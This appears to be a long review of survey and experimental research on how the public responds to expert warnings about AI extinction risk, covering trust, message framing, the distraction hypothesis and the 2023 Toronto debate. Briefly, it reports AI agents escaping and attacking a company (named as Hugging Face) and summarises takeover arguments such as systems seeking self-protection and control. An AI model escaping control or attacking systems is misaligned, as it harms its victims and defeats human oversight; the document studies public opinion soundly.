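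Other surveys suggest that people worry more about unintended consequences from AI than from science as a whole. In *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress*, 36% of Americans agreed that science creates unintended consequences and replaces old problems with new ones. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that 69.5% expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes, while 51.7% expected valuable ones. Differences in question wording probably explain some of the gap between 36% and 69.5%.

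### Warning and reassurance from the same profession

The public has the least confidence in AI scientists when it comes to unintended consequences, which should make Hinton's message easier to believe than LeCun's. A machine that gets rid of people to reduce carbon dioxide is an extreme unintended consequence, so people who already expect AI research to go wrong in smaller ways have accepted part of Hinton's argument. LeCun, by contrast, asks them to believe that engineers can foresee what their systems will do and contain them.

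But the doubts about honesty and values apply to both men. Some listeners may think Hinton helped cause the problem and has no special right to advise people about it, while others may admire him for criticising his own life's work. The survey can't show which reaction is more common, because its questions were about AI scientists as a group.

The score also doesn't prove that people had extinction in mind, since biased software and lost jobs are unintended consequences too. The same doubts could make an audience receptive to Bender. The warnings themselves may have lowered the score, since Hinton had been giving them for almost two years by February 2025. Walter and colleagues note that the public's concern fits the media's growing attention to AI's dangers, but say researchers still need to find out whether the coverage caused the concern.

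Scientists who warn about AI may also worry about looking like campaigners. Climate scientists have the same worry, but *Advocacy*, which draws on interviews with 47 of them, cites evidence that it is mostly unfounded. They could call for policies without losing credibility with the public, particularly already widely accepted ones such as cutting carbon dioxide emissions. If this also holds for AI, scientists risk little by calling for independent safety standards, which 86% of Americans supported making companies meet in Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, but may risk more by calling for a ban on a whole line of research.

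### Company heads

In the same poll, 3% of Americans had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% had some, 29% had not so much and 45% had none. Those leaders signed the 2023 statement on extinction and, in September 2026, called for slower development.

Many people who distrust the executives still worry about the danger. Of those polled, 74% had little or no trust in the executives and 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, so at least 47% held both views. These people may have heard the warning from someone they trust more, such as Hinton. They may also be afraid because they distrust the people in charge of the technology.

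The distrust extends beyond the United States. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons are not fans of the big AI companies. TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* describes an August 2026 survey in which young people were suspicious of leading AI figures, and nearly half expected AI to harm their careers.

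Executives who warn about AI don't necessarily damage their companies' reputations. Axios (2026) reports that Anthropic came 15th in that year's Axios Harris ranking of the 100 most visible brands, although Amodei has issued warnings more persistently than most company heads. However, people may have rated the company for its products, and the ranking came out in May, before Coxon resigned and Amodei published his essay.

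### Trust to do what?

People can agree with AI companies' advice while doubting that the companies have behaved responsibly. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 55% thought slowing down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad, but 73% worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm.

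Opinion of government is similarly mixed. Most people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards, but CBS News found that most Americans doubt government policy will ensure AI is used appropriately. These findings are consistent, since people can want the government to regulate AI and still doubt that it will succeed.

Few polls ask about university researchers separately, but in June 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans how much confidence they had in various groups, including university researchers, to develop AI in the public's interest. About half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers, who did slightly better than technology companies in general and much better than Facebook. The survey is too old to show what people think now. It also asked about developing AI, and an academic whom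 people trust to build a system might still be wrong about extinction.

The evidence on trust in the press is even less direct. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) reports net trust, the share of people who trust someone minus the share who don't. Americans gave themselves +16, their families +7 and their friends +5, and gave negative scores to everyone else in the survey, from news organisations to AI companies. But the questions seem to be about how each of them uses AI, and a reader who objects to a newspaper using a chatbot to write articles may still believe its reporters when they write about the danger of AI.

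YouGov asked Britons in December 2025 about trust in businesses' use of AI, and no sector came out positive. Such results show that people don't trust institutions to handle the technology, not that they believe nobody on the subject. That distrust is a reason to take warnings about AI seriously.

### Whether people think the warnings are sincere

No pollster appears to have asked the public whether AI companies' warnings are sincere or self-serving, though journalists have raised the suspicion that they are self-serving, as in Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026). CBS News asked people why AI companies encourage the use of AI, and the answers ranged from making everyday tasks easier to replacing workers, but a company may have different motives for selling a product and for warning about it.

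Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) came closest to separating people's reactions to a warning from their trust in the person giving it. Respondents read Musk's statements that AI is "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and much more dangerous than nuclear warheads. The warning made an impression on many of them, but a majority did not trust him to manage the risk. Musk runs an AI company, so people might agree with him about the danger and still not want him in charge of managing it. The result doesn't show how many thought he was exaggerating to help his business.

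LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports a September 2026 poll by the research firm Opinium, in which almost one in four British adults said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of warnings that it could threaten humanity. The vast majority had cut down rather than stopped. In YouGov's December survey, 37% of British adults said they never used AI. If that share had stayed about the same, the adults who stopped or cut down would make up nearly 40% of users.

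People who change their habits because of a warning presumably don't think it is only a sales pitch. But Opinium relied on self-reports, and people who were already tired of chatbots may have cited the warnings because they seemed a respectable reason. Using a chatbot less also does almost nothing to prevent extinction, so some may have been protesting against the companies or worrying about other harms.

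### Why people rejected the 2023 statement

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed Americans about the Center for AI Safety's statement and found that 59% agreed with it and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample to explain their answers, and sorted the explanations of the 31.2% who disagreed (about 340 people, judging by the published percentages).

| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
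|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

Of those who disagreed, 7.9% said both that other priorities mattered more and that AI was not a threat yet, and about half (36.0 + 21.6 − 7.9 = 49.7%) gave at least one of these reasons. Those who simply denied that AI would cause extinction made up about 7% of the whole sample.

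Many people who objected to the statement's priorities were responding to its mention of pandemics and nuclear war, and others cited climate change. A person who thinks nuclear war is more urgent could still support safety rules for AI, so disagreement with the statement is a poor measure of how many people dismiss the danger.

Only about ten people mentioned science fiction. This is weak evidence against the idea that films make warnings easy to dismiss, although people may not realise, or want to admit, that a film has influenced them. Suspicion of the signatories' motives was not a recurring reason either, perhaps because the sentence names nobody.

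Younger people who disagreed were more likely than older ones to say that other priorities mattered more (43.3% against 27.8%). Rethink Priorities had not predicted this difference and recommends checking it in a larger sample.

It also cautions that the reasons people give may be rationalisations they think of after reaching an opinion. In an experiment described by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the pair on the far right. When the researchers asked why, the shoppers talked about quality, and none of them mentioned the position. Someone who finds talk of extinction unpleasant or strange might similarly say that climate change is more urgent, because that is a sensible thing to say.

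A person may also have several reasons, any one of which would be enough. Persuading them that AI without a body could harm people, or that the danger is close, might then change nothing. The explanation "not yet" should have become somewhat less convincing since July 2026, when agents attacked a real company, but those who gave it may have switched to another objection.

### An expert's complaints can make AI look useful

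A speaker's expertise can also affect an audience in ways the speaker doesn't intend. In *Expertise and emotion* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), 102 participants recruited mainly through Chinese universities looked at 24 invented posts on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, all negative about AI. Half the posts appeared under the profiles of people whom other raters had judged to be experts, and half under those of non-experts. Each half included both emotional and calmer posts.

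Participants thought AI was more useful and easier to use when the complaint came from an expert. This fits Vinsel's idea of "criti-hype", in which a critic makes a technology look impressive by attacking it. But the experts included executives of AI companies and people who regularly recommend AI products, so participants may have inferred from their profiles alone that AI was worth using.

The more emotional posts affected participants' anxiety about AI whether or not the writer was an expert. The anxiety questions included whether AI might harm humans in pursuit of a goal, which is close to Hinton's concern. An alarming message may therefore make people anxious even if it doesn't come from an expert. The evidence is weak, though, because the participants were few and mostly students, and ChatGPT wrote the original posts, which were only a sentence or two long. Liu and colleagues also didn't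 ask whether anyone believed a particular warning.

### Party, gender, age and use

Politics has had little influence on how Americans see AI scientists. In February 2025, liberals rated them 0.28 points higher than conservatives did on a five-point scale, down from 0.48 a year earlier. The gap was 0.85 points for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists. Ideology explained about 2% of the variation in ratings of AI scientists, compared with 17% for scientists in general and 31% for climate scientists.

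People's media habits added little. Together with ideology, they explained about 7% of the differences in ratings of AI scientists, 38% for scientists in general and 49% for climate scientists. Walter and colleagues had measured these habits in March 2023, so some were probably out of date by 2025. They used the same media data for AI and for science in general, so this can't account for the contrast between the two. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, Walter concluded that AI had not become politicised in the United States, "at least not yet".

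Opinion of the companies has since divided along party lines. According to Axios, OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. AI scientists show the opposite pattern, with liberals rating them slightly higher than conservatives do. A warning from a professor and a promise from a company could therefore appeal to different parties.

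The parties still differ less over the danger itself. In Politico's September poll, 17% of Trump's voters and 17% of Harris's thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, according to Blaze Media's breakdown by 2024 vote. Including those who saw a significant or moderate risk, the shares were 61% of Trump's voters and 72% of Harris's. The gap was slightly wider on pausing AI development, which 44% of Trump's voters and 58% of Harris's supported.

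Women trust AI less than men do. Morning Consult found that 12% of women and 25% of men felt very positive about it. In Rethink Priorities' surveys, women were more likely than men to expect harm from AI and to support a pause and regulation, even though most of the best-known people giving the warnings are men.

Americans aged 65 and over and rural Americans are the most distrustful of AI. In each group, 48% did not trust it at all, about twice the rate among millennials and city dwellers. The age gap is narrowing, however, and Gallup (2026) found that younger adults' growing scepticism extends to how businesses use AI. In Britain, around a third of people aged 18 to 34 told Opinium that they had cut down on using AI or stopped, though younger people probably also used it more to begin with.

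Education makes less difference to opinion of the government, at least in the CBS News poll, where majorities at every level of education doubted that policy would ensure appropriate use of AI. Their reasons may differ by level of education, but the poll doesn't distinguish between them.

The Oxford Internet Institute describes British polling by Ipsos and the Tony Blair Institute in which people who used AI regularly also trusted it more. The Tony Blair Institute recommends a national programme of AI education to build public confidence. But people who trust AI have more reason to use it, so the link doesn't show that more use would produce more trust. American trends suggest it might not. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that about half of adults now use chatbots, many more than in the summer of 2024, yet Quinnipiac found in March 2026 that trust remained low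 and opinions were getting worse. Experience could still have made some users more trusting while bad news made the public as a whole less so.

### Rival experts side by side

No survey appears to have asked the same people to rate holders of the catastrophic-risk, present-harms and sceptical positions side by side. Ratings of AI scientists as a group can't fill the gap. If warners and reassurers are the only two kinds of AI scientist people think of, the group's rating is roughly:

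group rating = w × rating of warners + (1 − w) × rating of reassurers

Here *w* is how much warners count in people's idea of an AI scientist. If warners and reassurers count equally, AI scientists' trustworthiness score of 2.97 could mean that people gave warners 3.50, about the same as scientists in general, and reassurers 2.44. It could also mean the reverse, or that people rated both groups the same.

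The group rating is probably an even weaker guide to trust in advocates of the present-harms position, because many respondents may not count Bender, a linguist, or Hanna, a sociologist, as AI scientists. The public's greater worry about deepfakes and jobs doesn't show that it trusts these advocates more than Hinton, because people can reach the same conclusion as an expert they have never heard of.

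Many people distrust AI executives and also worry about human survival, so fear of AI can't depend entirely on trusting the company heads who warn about it. This overlap doesn't show whether these people would believe Hinton over LeCun. A pollster could ask them, but many would not recognise either name and would have to judge from whatever description the pollster gave.

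## Experiments that show people different messages

Researchers have also run experiments in which they randomly choose what people read, because polls can't show which article or speech made someone afraid of AI. They have tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people care less about present harms, and what makes such warnings convincing.

### The distraction hypothesis

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that talk of existential risk draws public concern away from AI's present harms. The editors of *Nature* made this claim in a June 2023 editorial, urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

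The British House of Lords also worried that fears for human existence, which it thought exaggerated, could distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The Lords did not rule out catastrophe. The same article objects to wealthy people in the global North deciding that extinction is the most important risk while they know little about suffering elsewhere.

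*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out the premises of the argument that talk of existential risk distracts people from the harm AI does today, and questions each one. According to the argument, such talk distracts people by increasing hype and investment and making technology executives more prominent. But ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the warnings. More investment also wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from dealing with bias, and companies have reason to worry about present harms that could damage their brands. The premise about executives is harder to dismiss, since executives who argue for regulating themselves could well draw attention away from present harms.

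Some of these critics expect individual readers to stop worrying about present harms, while others expect governments to neglect those harms. Experiments have tested only the claim about individuals.

### Three experiments with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi describe three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. All participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered each experiment, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

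Participants in three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about catastrophe, another only about present harms, and the third only about benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style or political slant wouldn't affect the answers.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, present harms and benefits. In February they rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi came to think this question mixed likelihood with severity, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

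The table shows how the ratings of people who read about catastrophe differed from the control group's. An asterisk marks a difference that was still statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| The same | 1–10 | | | +0.31 |
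| AI's capability of causing present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| The same | 1–10 | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The correction matters because the researchers had preregistered 69 hypotheses. With the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would probably make three or four of them appear confirmed even if all 69 were false.

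The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Six of the seven estimates for present harms also rose, though only one rise was significant after the correction. The ratings of present harms should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from them.

The exception fits the distraction hypothesis. In May, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, perhaps because a biased hiring program seems minor beside extinction. The drop narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051, against a threshold of 0.05). Hoes and Gilardi ran the June experiment partly to check such results, and found a rise of 0.11 points.

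The June result does not rule out a small fall. Its published P-value implies a standard error of about 0.15 points, so the true effect was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4. A simple average of the May and June estimates is a fall of about 0.15 points, which could easily be due to chance. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against a large distraction effect on individuals, but weaker evidence against a slight one. In University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is more cautious than the title of the article, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" happening at the expense of alertness to present ones.

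In June, participants thought AI was more able and more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had read. More surprisingly, they rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, whereas the American voters in Gruetzemacher's survey thought existential scenarios would do more damage. Participants may have taken a "significant" impact to mean one that would matter in their own lives, or they may have chosen high numbers for anything bad.

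### Newspapers, funders and lawmakers

Survey participants can give every danger the highest rating, but newspaper editors, charities and parliamentary committees have to choose which dangers to prioritize because they have limited front-page space, money or time.

If a committee has ten days for hearings on technology and spends three on loss of control, it has seven left for deepfakes, jobs and biased software, even if every member is as worried about these as before. But the talk of extinction might also persuade the committee to hold 15 days of hearings, which would leave more time for everything. Hoes and Gilardi's results are compatible with either outcome, because participants gave ratings and didn't have to divide a limited resource among the issues.

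The control group also differs from ordinary newspaper readers because it read no headlines. In a newspaper, a story about extinction may take the place of one about a wrongful arrest. If stories about wrongful arrests make readers more concerned about present harms, replacing them would lower that concern, even though the extinction story does not lower it directly. To measure this effect, researchers would need to compare people who read about catastrophe with people who read about present harms, rather than with the control group.

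*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the Zurich finding as evidence only about individuals, and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible. This could happen even if the public remained just as worried about those harms.

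There is little evidence about institutions, and it is indirect. Economic harms appeared in more than three times as many news articles as existential risk between 2022 and 2024, so warnings of extinction had clearly not stopped newspapers from covering job losses. Governments may have been more easily distracted. *Big bang, low bar* mentions that the question of existential risk had come up in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament before the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Officials who prepared for the summit could not spend those hours on biased welfare software, but without the warnings the government might have had them work on something other than AI.

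Researchers cannot randomly assign parliaments to hear warnings of extinction. They could compare how committees and funders divided their time and money before and after a prominent warning, such as the statement of May 2023. But ChatGPT was spreading at the same time, and it would be hard to separate its effect from that of the warning.

### Getting people to think of AI

Studies of what makes a warning effective seem to contradict each other, largely because they measure different outcomes. A person may think of AI as a possible cause of extinction but not a likely one. Someone who considers extinction from AI likely may still oppose a new law, or support one but never write to a politician about it.

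Alexia Georgiadis studied whether people think of AI at all. She worked for the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to make the public more aware of threats to human survival, so she had an interest in finding that its methods work. For *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* (2023), she ran ten surveys of 50 people each, in which she showed Americans and Dutch people news articles and videos, such as a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's warning.

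Before and after seeing a video or article, participants listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century. Georgiadis counted their awareness as higher if they added AI to the list or moved it up. Awareness rose in 40% of participants on average, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the video or article. Participants' average estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had more effect than articles.

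Georgiadis had no control group, so these figures probably exaggerate the effect of the articles and videos. People who have just watched a report on AI and extinction, and are then asked to list causes of extinction, will almost inevitably think of AI. They may also guess what the researcher hopes to find. A group that watched something unrelated and answered the same questions twice would have shown how much the answers change without the AI coverage.

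The answers people gave before seeing anything don't have this problem. In December 2022, about 7% of participants named AI among the three most likely causes of extinction. In the Observatory's April 2023 follow-up with 350 Americans, about 12% did. The spread of ChatGPT may explain the rise, but so may the change in sample, since the first group included Dutch people and the second did not. Both figures are far below the 46% of Americans who told YouGov in 2023 that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. Many people evidently worry about the danger when a pollster mentions it but don't think of it themselves.

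### Fear and belief

Johanna, a master's student at the University of Oxford, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none, and measured how great they thought the risk from AI was. All three explained that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe if someone misused them or they got out of control. One dealt only with the dangers, another stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

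The frightening article raised people's ratings of existential risk the most and the hopeful one the least. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9% of those who read the frightening article chose 7, compared with 2% of the control group. Readers of the frightening article were also a third as likely as the control group to choose 1.

Readers also found the frightening article less credible, which seems to have weakened its effect. A campaigner who makes an article more alarming may therefore frighten some readers but make others disbelieve it.

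This explanation is less certain than the effect itself, because Johanna randomly assigned the articles but not how frightened people felt or how far they believed what they read. She also used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could have produced the result, as a commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out. Johanna cautions that this was her first study of the kind and that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Lightspeed Grants, a fund associated with efforts to reduce existential risk, paid for part of the study.

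More recent evidence also suggests that a warning can change people's views in a single sitting. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave Americans several articles to read and analysed the answers of 815 who passed a comprehension test. Of these, 97 had read excerpts about catastrophic risks and major social harms, and their views of AI changed substantially. Because the excerpts covered both, the result doesn't show whether the passages on catastrophe alone would have had this effect.

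The other 718 participants read neutral explanations of AI, which gave Hou's team the comparison that Georgiadis lacked. Some read that nobody fully understands how AI models "think" and make decisions, while others read the same material without the humanlike language. The wording made little or no difference to their views, including on whether people might lose control of AI. Critics of AI hype often object to such language because they think it makes machines seem more capable and independent than they are. This evidence suggests that a single reading does little harm, though years of exposure might do more.

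### Support for new rules

On average, readers of each of the three Oxford articles became more supportive of creating a federal agency to regulate AI, similar to the one that approves drugs. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were small enough to be chance. Johanna posted her results on the Effective Altruism Forum, where an automatically generated summary nevertheless included the claim that the hopeful appeal "creates greater support for AI regulation".

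Johanna suggests that the hopeful article did well because it made regulation seem more likely to work, and people who thought it would work were more willing to support it. This makes sense, since someone who thinks nobody can control AI has little reason to want an agency that tries. But she did not randomly assign this belief either, and people who already favoured regulation may simply have said it would work.

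The frightening article increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. People who felt afraid were more likely to support the pause, and people who felt hopeful were less likely to. A hopeful reader may think a pause is unnecessary because researchers are already making AI safe. The best tone for a campaign may therefore depend on whether its goal is a regulator or a pause.

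People may support AI safety measures without being persuaded that catastrophe is likely. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that the research firm held in July and August 2026, in which Americans used dials to show their reactions to a script. Participants supported six measures, including government safety tests, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Engagious gives no figures, and it calls the script "pro-safety", so participants were reacting to arguments for one side.

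Campaigners on present harms also test their messages. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three experiments with 7,867 American adults, conducted between July 2022 and March 2023. Participants read a short message about AI and bias, shown for at least 30 seconds, and then answered questions about AI and policies to prevent it from causing harm. A control group answered the questions without reading a message. FrameWorks Institute now advises researchers and advocates to avoid stories of inevitable harm and to explain how people can design AI to reduce bias. This advice is similar to Johanna's about showing that regulation can work. But most of the experiments' participants answered before chatbots became part of ordinary life, and the institute wrote the advice for people who want to change how the public discusses AI.

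In a pilot study with 250 people, FrameWorks also found that some definitions of AI made people less inclined to describe it as sentient. One explained that AI finds patterns in data but has no awareness or consciousness. People who learn this may find an AI takeover less plausible, even though Hinton's carbon dioxide example doesn't depend on the machine being conscious.

### What would make people act

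*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports on a test of 18 messages by the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. In October 2025 the three organisations asked people what would make them sign a petition or contact a politician. The test used three messages for each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

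The researchers showed each of 1,063 Americans four messages at a time and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Each person did this 15 times, so they saw each message about three times on average. In the simplest way of scoring such a test, a message's score is:

(times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. According to the abstract, existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came fourth out of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

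A message can score low and still persuade people, because participants had to call one of the four messages the least compelling even if all four made them want to act. The average can also hide a committed minority. Suppose 5% of American adults would sign a petition about extinction but not one about jobs. That is more than 12 million people, yet extinction could still come last because everyone else preferred other themes.

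Jobs ranked first, but that result also needs to be interpreted with caution. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own employment with politics, because many thought it was up to them to retrain. People can find a message compelling for reasons that wouldn't lead them to sign a petition. The messages about children performed more consistently across different wordings.

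Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that messages about extinction did badly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how quickly something grows when it keeps doubling, and engage more with information that relates to their own lives. They acknowledge that these ideas come from other fields and that they have no direct evidence the ideas apply to AI. The Oxford results don't fit the idea about avoiding reminders of death well, because people who had read the frightening article were more willing than the control group to look for information about AI's risks and to discuss them. However, these effects were small, and the hopeful article had them too.

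Apart from that, the two studies are compatible. Johanna compared people who had read articles about catastrophe with people who had read nothing, and found that the articles raised perceived risk. The message test compared catastrophe with other subjects, and found that people considered those subjects better reasons to act. Someone might read an article about catastrophe, raise their estimate of the danger from 2 to 4 out of 7, and still be more likely to sign a petition about their child's chatbot than one about catastrophe.

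Neither study recorded any action. The message test covered what would move people, and Johanna asked what they intended to do in the next six months. Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at Google searches, which do reflect something people did. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low apart from a brief peak in May 2023. Searches about AI and suicide rose sharply in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. But a search shows curiosity, and the effect of one widely reported case may not last.

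Trippenbach and colleagues believe that AI could cause human extinction. They recommend campaigning on jobs and children because this could lead governments to require safety tests and independent audits, which might later help prevent a catastrophe. Their results are unwelcome to most people who campaign about extinction, which makes it less likely that they simply found what they hoped to find, but the results do support the kind of campaign that an agency such as Blue State could run. Their plan reverses the distraction hypothesis, since they hope to use attention to present harms to reduce the existential risk. They admit that it could fail if governments stop at minor measures such as age limits for chatbots.

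### Who gives the warning

In its April 2023 follow-up, Existential Risk Observatory also examined whether people respond more to outlets they trust. Awareness rose in 52% of those who saw an item from *The Economist* and in about 30% of those who saw one from Fox News. More than 80% of the first group said they trusted the item they saw to some degree, compared with just under 60% of the second. The Observatory concluded that warnings from reputable sources work better.

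This conclusion goes beyond the evidence. With only 50 people per item, the 22-point gap between *The Economist* and Fox News only just exceeds its margin of error of about 19 points. The items differed in length, argument and speaker as well as outlet.

The content of an article seems to have mattered a good deal. Both articles carried the name of the magazine *Time*, but people's average estimate of the probability of extinction rose by 11 points after Yudkowsky's and by only about 4 after the one by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy. The Observatory published this result even though Barten, its director, co-wrote the article with the smaller effect.

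To isolate the effect of a message's source, researchers need to attribute the same text to different sources. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, did this with 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI could cut the energy that buildings use, and others read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland does. For each message, half the readers saw it attributed to a scientific source and half to a news article. A control group read nothing.

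Participants then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to +100 (positive). The bad news lowered ratings by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from the news. The good news raised them by about 20 points with either source. The source made a significant difference on only one question, where good news from scientists made people slightly keener on fridges with AI. With so many questions, one such result could easily be due to chance.

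The two sources were not very different, though. The news articles also reported scientific findings, so readers could see both versions as backed by science. The sources also didn't disagree, so the experiment can't show how readers respond when Hinton and LeCun contradict each other. Finally, energy use is easier to measure than the chance of extinction, and people may rely more on a speaker's reputation when no measurement is available.

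The bad news about electricity also made people 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general. Similarly, in the Zurich experiment of February 2024, headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing present harms. Concern about one danger from AI may therefore increase concern about others rather than distract from them.

In its July groups, Engagious supported the warning of catastrophe by citing the company heads Musk, Altman and Amodei, which persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. In August it replaced these citations with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped and attacked Hugging Face. Engagious reports a sizable effect, and many participants were horrified. Most of them had not heard of the attack.

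Engagious had also rewritten other parts of the script and recruited no comparison group for the August sessions, so the incident may not fully explain the August results. The August script acknowledged that the danger sounds like a Hollywood film, and participants responded by mentioning films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The comparison does not seem to have made them dismiss the warning, perhaps because they had just heard about a real attack.

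Naming many experts might work better than naming a few executives. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which messages about scientific consensus raised support for "socially good" uses of AI. People who warn of extinction can't honestly copy this method, because researchers have not reached a consensus about that risk. They could say that about half of the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey put the risk at 10% or more, but a message about divided experts might not have the same effect.

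### How long the effects last

Hoes and Gilardi, Georgiadis, Johanna, and Brodeur's team all recorded people's answers in the same session as the message. Hou's participants took 38 minutes on average to finish the whole study, including the questions before the reading. These experiments therefore show what people think shortly after a warning, when they still remember it well and have heard no reply to it.

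Georgiadis's summary cites earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted, but she did not follow up with her own participants. If people forget who gave a warning about AI, as Hovland and Weiss's students seemed to forget their sources, a warning from a distrusted executive could become more influential over time and one from a respected scientist less so.

Outside an experiment, a person who reads Hinton's warning may see LeCun's answer the next day, or hear the warning again every week for a year. Researchers could measure how much of the warning's effect lasts by randomly assigning people to read it alone or with the answer, then questioning them again a month later.

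## Audience votes before and after debates and talks

At a public debate, people hear both a warning and a reply to it, usually over more than an hour. Some organisers ask the audience the same question before and after. Audiences choose to come, so their answers are a poor guide to public opinion, but they can show how interested people respond when they hear the arguments at length.

### The debate in Toronto

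On 22 June 2023, about three weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction, four scientists debated before a sold-out audience at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* gives the motion as "AI research and development poses an existential threat." Bengio and Tegmark argued for it, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it. All four set out their main arguments beforehand in interviews with the moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, for The Hub (2023).

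Bengio expected that once machines smarter than people were easy to get, somebody would give them dangerous instructions, deliberately or by mistake. He also cited instrumental convergence, the idea that a system pursuing almost any goal has reason to protect itself and control the people around it. He didn't know whether such machines were three or thirty years away, but thought work on safety should start immediately.

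Tegmark described three ways AI could wipe people out. A system might relentlessly pursue a goal that conflicts with ours, much as people have destroyed species by clearing rainforest for money. A person who wanted to kill as many people as possible might use an obedient system to do it. Or companies, armies and governments that left their decisions to AI might outcompete those that didn't, until people were neither in control nor needed. He thought this last danger was the most obvious and the least discussed.

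LeCun compared making AI safe to making jet engines safe. He argued that nobody could have made jet engines safe in 1930, before anyone knew how to build a jet airliner, and that nobody has yet designed an AI as capable as a person. He expected engineers to build one gradually, and to stop if they couldn't make it safe, as they did with nuclear-powered cars. He also argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. People have that desire, he said, because they evolved as a social species, and orangutans lack it. He accepted that current language models were "intrinsically unsafe", but bet that they would disappear within five years. That period ends in June 2028, and in 2026 the leading companies still rely on such models.

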